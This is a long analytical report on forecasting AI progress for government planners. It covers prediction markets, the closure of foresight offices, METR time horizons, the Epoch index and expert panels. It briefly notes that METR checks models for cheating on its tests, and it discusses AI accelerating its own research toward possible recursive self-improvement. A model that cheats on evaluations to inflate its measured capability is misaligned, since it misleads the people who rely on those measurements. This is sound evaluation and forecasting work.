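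IARPA also tried forecasting technology. In January 2014, George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) announced a public prediction market with questions "from aerospace to zoology". The market replaced an earlier one on world events, as the economist Robin Hanson explained in *Announcing: SciCast*. Both markets used a design by Hanson that lets people bet on how one event would change the chance of another. These bets produce the kind of conditional forecast that Sarma and colleagues recommend.

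One early SciCast question asked whether Amazon would deliver packages commercially by drone by the end of 2017, and the market's forecast was slightly above 50%. Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in a small British trial in December 2016 and started regular American deliveries only in 2022, so a grader could have argued for either answer. Both answers would have given the forecast about the same score, because it was so close to 50%.

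SciCast attracted more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that it beat "accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%". That figure is a best case and combines AI with every other field, so it is poor evidence on whether SciCast could have warned anyone about AlexNet's successors, which were improving quickly at the time.

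A later public platform had more direct questions about AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started it as Foretell, and a University of Maryland laboratory then ran it as INFER. RAND took it over in February 2024 and later renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's *About INFER* listed early warning for national security first among the platform's uses.

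Most of its known AI questions concerned competition between countries and companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, RAND introduces the topic with the question of whether the US advantage in AI will grow or shrink. According to RAND (2024), its researchers used the crowd to study whether China could make its own advanced chipmaking machines, and an unnamed government client asked for forecasts that included China's AI technology. These are reasonable questions for a government, but they don't address what the next model will be able to do.

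Even a question about a specific model could miss a large gain in AI capability. RAND lists a question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so the correct answer was no. But a company can improve its models a great deal without using a new name, or give the new name to a modest update. Officials would have learned more from a question about a score on a hard benchmark.

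It is also hard to tell how accurate the platform was on AI, because it ranked forecasters by how much they beat the crowd, as RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Suppose the crowd gives a breakthrough a 10% chance and one forecaster gives it 30%. If it happens, the crowd scores 0.81 and the forecaster 0.49, where lower is better. The forecaster would rank well, though an official reading either forecast would have thought the breakthrough unlikely. For the same reason, RAND's finding that its 50 "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the crowd in 2024 doesn't show that either group was accurate.

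The platform has now closed, but RAND keeps a read-only archive of 409 questions, 298 of them scored, with 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. The archive shows how the crowd's forecast moved on each scored question, so a researcher could still work out the crowd's absolute accuracy on AI. This would be useful and take little work.

### Why agencies did not use the market

The classified market failed even though 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council took responsibility for the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job because the agency funds research. The money ran out in 2020. One person interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished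 intelligence reports had ever cited the market.

To find out why, they interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these projects and sorted the answers under five explanations. One answer could count towards several.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use it, and no office owned it | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 56% |
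| People did not know how accurate it was | 48% |
| It was hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust a method they could not follow | 8% |

Samotin and colleagues think the most basic problem is decision-makers' lack of interest. If a senior official regularly asked for the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to supply it, so many interviewees wanted a high-level "champion".

The percentages deserve some caution because the key interview question was how to make new forecasting projects permanent. People asked for a remedy will naturally talk about sponsors, budgets and offices, even if something else ended the last project. All three researchers had also published with the Good Judgment Project's leaders, which may be why they treat the platforms' value as largely settled and focus on explaining the failure to use them.

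The agencies may instead have had good reasons for their lack of interest. An interviewee who had worked as an analyst thought the market was for "people who were bored". That is harsh, but the comparison with ordinary reports was so weak that sceptical analysts were not obviously misinformed. Another interviewee argued that most big decisions do not depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Under the cost and loss rule, this is often correct, because the difference changes the decision only if the precaution costs between 20% and 40% of the loss it would prevent.

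A second possibility is that agencies dislike having their accuracy measured. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence does not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report from experience in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people inside the agencies resist such checks and prefer critical review. One of Samotin's interviewees suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. This probably explains the third row of the table, since nobody can show that a market improves on the usual reports if those reports are not scored.

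Secrecy is a weaker explanation. An article in the security outlet War on the Rocks argues that classified work splits analysts into narrow compartments and hierarchies. Secrecy also limits who can trade, and markets work badly with few traders. But Foretell and its successors were open to the public, attracted about as many forecasts as the classified market, and also shut down.

The remaining explanation, that the forecasts had no owner and no customer, fits the history best. Agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training materials, which analysts could use without anyone's permission. Putting the project's forecasts into finished reports would have required an office to commission, check and deliver them, and none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to do so. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes an exception that also fits this explanation, in which the State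 Department bureau that deals with narcotics and law enforcement used forecasting tournaments itself.

The closure of the RAND platform suggests that a forecasting platform needs a champion among its customers. Jason Matheny managed the IARPA programme behind SciCast and later became RAND's chief executive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes his view that an improvement of one percentage point in some forecasts could be worth tens of billions of dollars. The platform closed even though it would be hard to find a better-placed supporter among those supplying forecasts.

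The National Intelligence Council had announced a new pilot of crowd forecasting by June 2022, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, advised combining people's stated probabilities instead of running another market, and placing the system in a central office such as ODNI. In 2026, RAND researchers were still making the case for forecasting to intelligence analysts. Their paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), presents forecasting as an addition to the methods analysts already use, which seems more realistic than asking them to defer to a crowd's forecasts.

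### Global Trends and its closure

The National Intelligence Council also published *Global Trends* about every four years from 1997. This unclassified report described broad forces and scenarios up to twenty years ahead.

The 2017 edition of Global Trends warned that AI and robotics could make technology change faster than it ever had, and that some experts feared societies would not adapt in time. The 2021 edition, which looked to 2040, forecast that AI would reach almost every part of life, including medicine, work and war. It mentioned AI that matches or exceeds human understanding as a future possibility. Its five scenarios were mainly about rivalry between great powers, the health of democracies and an environmental crisis, and none depended on a sudden gain in AI.

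ChatGPT came out 20 months after the 2021 edition of *Global Trends*. The report gave readers useful warning that AI was going to matter, but no particular reason to prepare then instead of ten years later. Because it is published every four years, it also could not have corrected this quickly.

In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote the reports. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* claims that the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for", and that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards to advance a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. Former officials instead told The New York Times that material in the report, especially on climate change, had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight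 Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

The fact sheet includes no quotations from the draft, so readers cannot judge the charge of poor standards for themselves. The complaint about priorities is different, because analysts writing a long-range report are supposed to be able to tell a president that the current priorities are wrong. Cost does not seem to have been the main issue, since the fact sheet lists savings for several other offices that Gabbard cut back, from $7 million to $40 million a year, but none for this one.

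Congress had closed its own foresight body, the Office of Technology Assessment, thirty years earlier. It created the office in 1972 to advise its committees and stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans won control of both houses. The office cost about $22 million a year. Supporters of the closure argued that Congress should cut its own budget first, that the office's studies took too long, and that other organisations could do the work. Defenders replied that closing the office would save very little and that Congress would lose technical advice independent of lobbyists and the executive branch.

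The complaint about speed was partly justified, since a study that takes more than a year may arrive after the vote it was meant to inform. But slowness was a reason to speed up the reports, and Congress instead went without a comparable office for decades. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, set up a larger technology assessment team only in 2019.

Different people closed the two bodies for different reasons, but both closures show how vulnerable this kind of work is. The Office of Technology Assessment was closed even though its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Neither body had a published record of what it got right and wrong, like the one NISTEP keeps for Japan. A good record might not have saved them, but without one their defenders had to argue from reputation.

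### What capacity exists in 2026

The National Intelligence Council still exists but no longer has a separate long-range group. In March 2026 it prepared the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report to Congress that concentrates on current and near-term threats to the country. The council can draw on all the intelligence agencies for this work, which ODNI's *2026 ATA* (2026) presents as "strategic warning".

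IARPA has moved in the same direction. Gabbard told it to invest in solutions to near-term problems rather than long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. The 2011 tournament might have struggled to get funding under that rule, because nobody knew beforehand whether its methods would work.

Outside the agencies, researchers at RAND still work on forecasting methods. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus propose a way to combine scenarios with probabilities. Planners write scenarios, break each one down into signs that it is coming true, and ask a crowd how likely each sign is. When one of these questions resolves in a surprising way, they revise the scenario. For example, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research could yield a question about how much of a leading company's code AI will write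 by a certain date.

This would fix weaknesses in both *Global Trends*, which gave no probabilities, and the tournaments, whose questions were often too narrow to guide a policy. But it needs a government office to choose the issue and act on the answers, which the earlier projects lacked. For AI, the most obvious need is in two newer offices, CAISI (the government's centre for testing AI models) and a White House task force created in 2026.

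## How Epoch AI and METR track the trend in AI capabilities

METR and Epoch AI base their forecasts on test results, whereas the English scanners, the Japanese panels and the American forecasting crowds all relied on people's judgement. Both groups plot each new model's scores against its release date and extend the trend line. METR scores a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and Epoch AI uses its combined index. The UK government already cites both groups in its planning documents, so a jump that they fail to predict this way will probably surprise officials too.

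### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025 and later revised the figures. They worked in four steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. The shortest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?) and the longest take more than a day of work.
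2. They had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks against the clock, over 800 attempts in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than usual. For 21 tasks they had no timings and estimated the length.
3. They ran each model about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a success or a failure.
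4. For each model, they fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives its chance of success on a task of any length.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes has a β of about 0.86 and should complete about 20% of five-hour tasks.

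A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the model works alone for two hours. Models usually finish much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

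METR's human testers were new to each task, so their times may also overstate how long an experienced insider would need. When Kwa and colleagues compared people's times on some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of an experienced insider's work.

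### From 4 minutes to 12 hours

The March 2025 paper reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone can extend a trend like that:

later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), citing METR, put the horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon had followed the old trend of doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 39 minutes after those 23 months (4 × 2^(23/7)). The February 2026 figure was about 18 times higher. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. By the formula for a sudden gain, applied to doublings instead of points, the models were about two and a half years ahead of the old trend, though they built up that lead over about two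 years and several releases.

METR's own numbers support both ends of this calculation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with 228 tasks, gives 3.6 minutes for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes as a METR researcher that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is an enormous range, but it changes the doubling time less than one might fear:

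| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings since 4 minutes | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 10.0 | 2.3 |

Even the bottom figure is eight times what the seven-month trend implied.

The starting date makes more difference. METR gives the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so the best models barely improved on this measure over the next year. Counting from March 2023 instead of March 2024 gives one doubling every 4.6 months. METR's fitted trends also vary with the starting date, with a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. "Every three months" is therefore a fair description of the period since March 2024, which followed a year of little improvement. A planner could reasonably use a slower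 figure, but not seven months. At that rate, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would have grown to less than two hours by February 2026.

Another concern is METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data without this assumption and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the growth in time horizons during 2024 reflected a smaller gain in capability than it appeared to. But this can't explain most of the rise. METR gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes, which is already above the range where difficulty barely changed. Horizons reached 12 hours a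 year later, which is still a doubling about every 3.3 months.

The human timings add some error, but most of it cancels out of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

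METR partly anticipated the faster pace. Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and their tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days when they used only 2024's models. They put little confidence in this recent trend because it rested on seven models. Even the 143-day pace, starting from 4 minutes in March 2024, leads to only two hours by February 2026. Extending the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, with doubling every seven months, gives 12 hours in about November 2026. A model reached 12 hours nine months earlier, in February 2026.

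### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

METR has to build and time its own tasks. Epoch AI reuses scores from other people's benchmarks (41 benchmarks by mid-2026). It has to make those scores comparable, because a model that gets 60% on a hard test may well be better than one that gets 90% on an easy test.

Epoch's solution comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and links them with another logistic curve:

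expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once.

Models that took several tests let Epoch compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90% on it. B also takes a hard test and scores 20%, while model C scores 60%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is 22 points more capable than A, and C is 18 points more capable than B. So C is 40 points above A, though A and C never took the same test. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

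The same formula shows how a benchmark saturates. The original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 on Epoch's scale. A model at 140 should score about 25% on it and a model at 150 about 72%, so the test separates them well. A model at 169 should score 99.3% and one at 174 99.8%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. The index can remain useful after any single benchmark saturates, but only as long as people keep producing harder ones. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

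### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on this index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the test used only the 17 that set a new record.

Epoch fitted one straight line to the 17 records, then two lines joined at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one because they can bend, so Epoch compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise each extra parameter and on which lower is better. The broken line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. The BIC difference means that the data favour a break by about six to one. When Epoch redrew the sample at random 2,000 times, the broken line scored better 80% to 90% of the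 time.

That is decent evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence of how much or when. Epoch's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace for the new pace, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. Epoch also didn't test its trend line, which changes slope at a single point, against a smooth curve showing a gradual speed-up, which could fit just as well.

The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. Epoch published its finding in late December 2025, so the break took about 20 months to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, reports that detection took about three months in simulations.

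The difference probably has two causes. The first is that the index did not exist until autumn 2025. If it had existed earlier, the signs would have been fairly clear by April 2025. The best score was about 127 at the break and would have reached about 136 a year later at the old pace, but o3 scored almost 147. That was 11 points above the old trend, equal to 1.3 years of progress at the old pace.

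Epoch's date is also probably too early, because its two trend lines have to meet at the break. Epoch AI concluded in its April 2026 follow-up that reasoning models brought a one-off leap as well as a faster pace. If so, the steeper line will start before the leap. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Counting from then, the delay was about 15 months. METR published its hint of a faster trend in March 2025, six months after o1-preview.

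Few people changed their expectations much because of that hint. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, and that he often put his own forecasts halfway between the two trends. That was sensible with seven data points, but it also shows how a change of pace can keep surprising people long after someone has noticed it.

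Confirming the break did not settle how fast progress would be afterwards. For the follow-up, Epoch tried eight shapes of curve and judged each by how well it predicted scores up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on the three measures that had sped up, but several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and they give very different forecasts for a year or two ahead. The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies have not concentrated their training on that kind of work.

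### Where the measures stood in November 2026

In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 11 November newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 was about six points above trend, or five to six months of progress. This estimate starts from GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixes at 150 and did not change when it adopted a new statistical method, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026. Fifteen months at 14 points a year brings the trend from 150 to about 168. Missing a change of pace can do far more damage to a plan than a single surprising model. A planner who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 and kept assuming the pre-2024 pace of 8.3 points a year would have expected about 150 in November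 2026, which is nearly three years behind the real score at that pace.

The pace may have changed a second time. METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

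Epoch's public scores fit that result for Anthropic. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.4 in September 2025, a gain of 12.5 points a year. The gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2, which scored 174, was about 25 points a year. The comparison is rough because the statistical method changed. Anthropic was also catching up, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 154 in November 2025, and the best score from any company rose by 20 points over the following year. So progress across the industry probably sped up less than Anthropic's did.

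METR published this about 13 months after the date it gives for the change, which is faster than Epoch's 20 months. But outsiders cannot check much of it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid giving other AI developers information that could speed up their work. That motive is reasonable, but a government that wants to judge the claim still has to rely on METR's word.

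Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how an unfamiliar interactive environment behaves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

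If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, going from 1% to 79% would require a gain of 28 points on Epoch's index, or two years at the usual pace, but it took eight months. Either this test has a much steeper slope, or models improved at this kind of problem far faster than they did in general. Nobody could have worked out in March which it would be, because a new benchmark has no earlier trend to extend. Designers also tend to pick problems that current models fail, so scores on most new benchmarks start near zero and are little guide to how far away success is.

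### What history says about jumps

A trend line can't predict a jump, but past jumps might indicate how often to expect one. The usual source for this base rate is the AI Impacts study of 38 technology trends, 20 of which had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Planners need to convert this figure to an annual probability before they can use it. If the trends covered a century each on average, a typical trend had at most about a 0.7% chance per year of a jump that size.

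That figure is little help in planning for AI, where much smaller jumps matter. AI's record is more relevant, though short. Epoch's data show one clear change of pace in four years, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests a second about a year later. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate, but a government has better grounds for assuming another change within three years than for assuming a steady pace.

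The largest jump AI Impacts found also shows where earlier warning can come from. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, though not clearly ahead in power per dollar. Physicists predicted them because they knew about a new mechanism, nuclear fission, and could calculate roughly what it might do. No study of explosives would have led to that prediction. Fission was discovered in December 1938, and physicists had warned President Roosevelt by the autumn of 1939, almost six years before the first test.

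Reasoning models were also a new mechanism, though a more modest one. An official who took o1-preview as a reason to expect faster progress would have done so 15 months before the change appeared in Epoch's statistics. But AI companies constantly announce new training methods, most of which change little, and officials have no calculation like the physicists' to identify the important ones in advance.

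### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some researchers have argued that individual abilities appear suddenly even when overall progress is smooth. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example is simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

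Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. On a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. One wrong digit makes a five-digit answer wrong, so when a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the jump largely disappeared.

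Both papers can be right, because they use scores to answer different questions. Someone who needs correct sums gets no benefit from four right digits out of five, so for that user the ability does appear late and suddenly. A forecaster cares whether anything measurable was improving beforehand, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that something often was. They did not show that a forecaster would know in advance which partial score to watch. The choice is obvious for addition but not for finding a serious flaw in a large program, since a model that is halfway to finding the flaw may look the same as one that is nowhere near.

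Later research has made the problem look more manageable. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared around 100 public models on a common scale of capability. It found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve on that scale, which could be predicted from weaker models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that giving a weak model extra training on a task it could not yet do made the ability appear earlier. The results could sometimes be used to predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

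Computing power for leading models was growing about four to five times a year when that study came out, so a factor of four gave a little under a year of warning. That would be very useful to a government, but someone has to suspect the ability, write a test for it and run extra training on a company's unreleased model. The method also dates from a period when companies improved models mainly by making them bigger, and it may work less well now that much of the gain comes from other kinds of training.

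### Measuring after the release

Both trackers now have trouble measuring the strongest models. METR's expanded set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. When the Government Office for Science published its 12-hour figure in June, that figure was four months old and METR's measure had already reached its limit.

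METR responded with a new set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and some that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026) reports a similar result at Epoch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models tried tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Both trend lines draw more on work that a computer can mark, where models have improved fastest, so they are a better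 guide to AI capability in programming and hacking than in management or policy advice.

Timing is the more basic limitation for anyone who wants a warning. METR's log of updates and Epoch's list of release dates together show how soon each result came out:

| Model | Public release | METR's result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
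| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

METR needs at least a week or two to run the tests and check for cheating. It had its GPT-5 results ready at release because OpenAI had let it test the model beforehand. The other three models were public for weeks before METR published their time horizons, and METR skips some models altogether.

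The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons gives planners some notice. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that, if horizons double every seven months, the best models will go from a 50% to an 80% success rate on a given task in about 14 months. If they double every three months, this takes about six months. The exact figure is uncertain because METR (2026) thinks its 80% horizons may be about 20% too low. But a security agency that sees a model complete a dangerous task on half its attempts can assume that a reliable version is probably two doublings away, and can start preparing without having to predict a jump. However, a 50% success rate may already be enough for an attacker who can try again after failing.

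## Expert panels and superforecasters on AI progress

AI researchers may know about a promising training method months before it affects any model's scores, so an expert panel could in principle warn of a jump that a trend line based on past scores would miss. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, has run two large projects that asked experts for AI forecasts precise enough to check against what happened. In both, experts and superforecasters mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

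### The 2022 tournament

The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and other threats. Over four stages of forecasting and argument, they answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the survival of humanity. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

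By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened in four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
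| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores (the squared error of each forecast) were 0.955 and 0.835. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have beaten the experts by only 0.007, but because it succeeded, they did worse by 0.12. The superforecasters' lower forecast was the better one only if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

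The gap between the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% could also have changed a decision. Under the cost and loss rule, a precaution that cost 5% of the loss it would prevent was worth taking at the experts' probability but not at the superforecasters'.

The same improvements in training helped models on all four tests, so one mistake about the general pace of AI probably explains most of the errors in the table. That mistake was important, but it is weaker evidence against either group than four independent errors would be.

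Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts did better on AI, but they also expected faster progress in green technology, where they were wrong. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. The AI experts' lead may therefore partly reflect a general optimism among specialists about their own fields, which happened to be correct for AI.

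Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened. They would do badly when a trend breaks, as extrapolating from METR's old seven-month doubling time did after 2024.

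Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so officials could not use the short-term results to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

### How the expert panel works

A single tournament cannot show whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, known as LEAP, which it plans to survey every month for three years. The panel has 339 experts:

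- 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors
- 76 people from the AI industry
- 68 economists
- 119 people who work on AI policy

The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly wave has its own theme, such as robotics or security. Panelists give probabilities or a range of likely values, and explain their reasoning in writing. As questions resolve, the institute can score each panelist's forecasts and find out which people and groups are most accurate.

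About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Two ministers who each consult one or two experts may therefore get very different answers. Knowing the experts' professions would hardly help predict those answers. The institute compared the professions with each other on each question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

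Only 20 of the 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when the panel began. Most of the others learn about a new model when the public does, so the panel is useful for finding out what well-informed outsiders expect but provides little information about progress that companies haven't made public.

### The panel's forecasts against outcomes

In Wave 4, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released while panelists were still answering, scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

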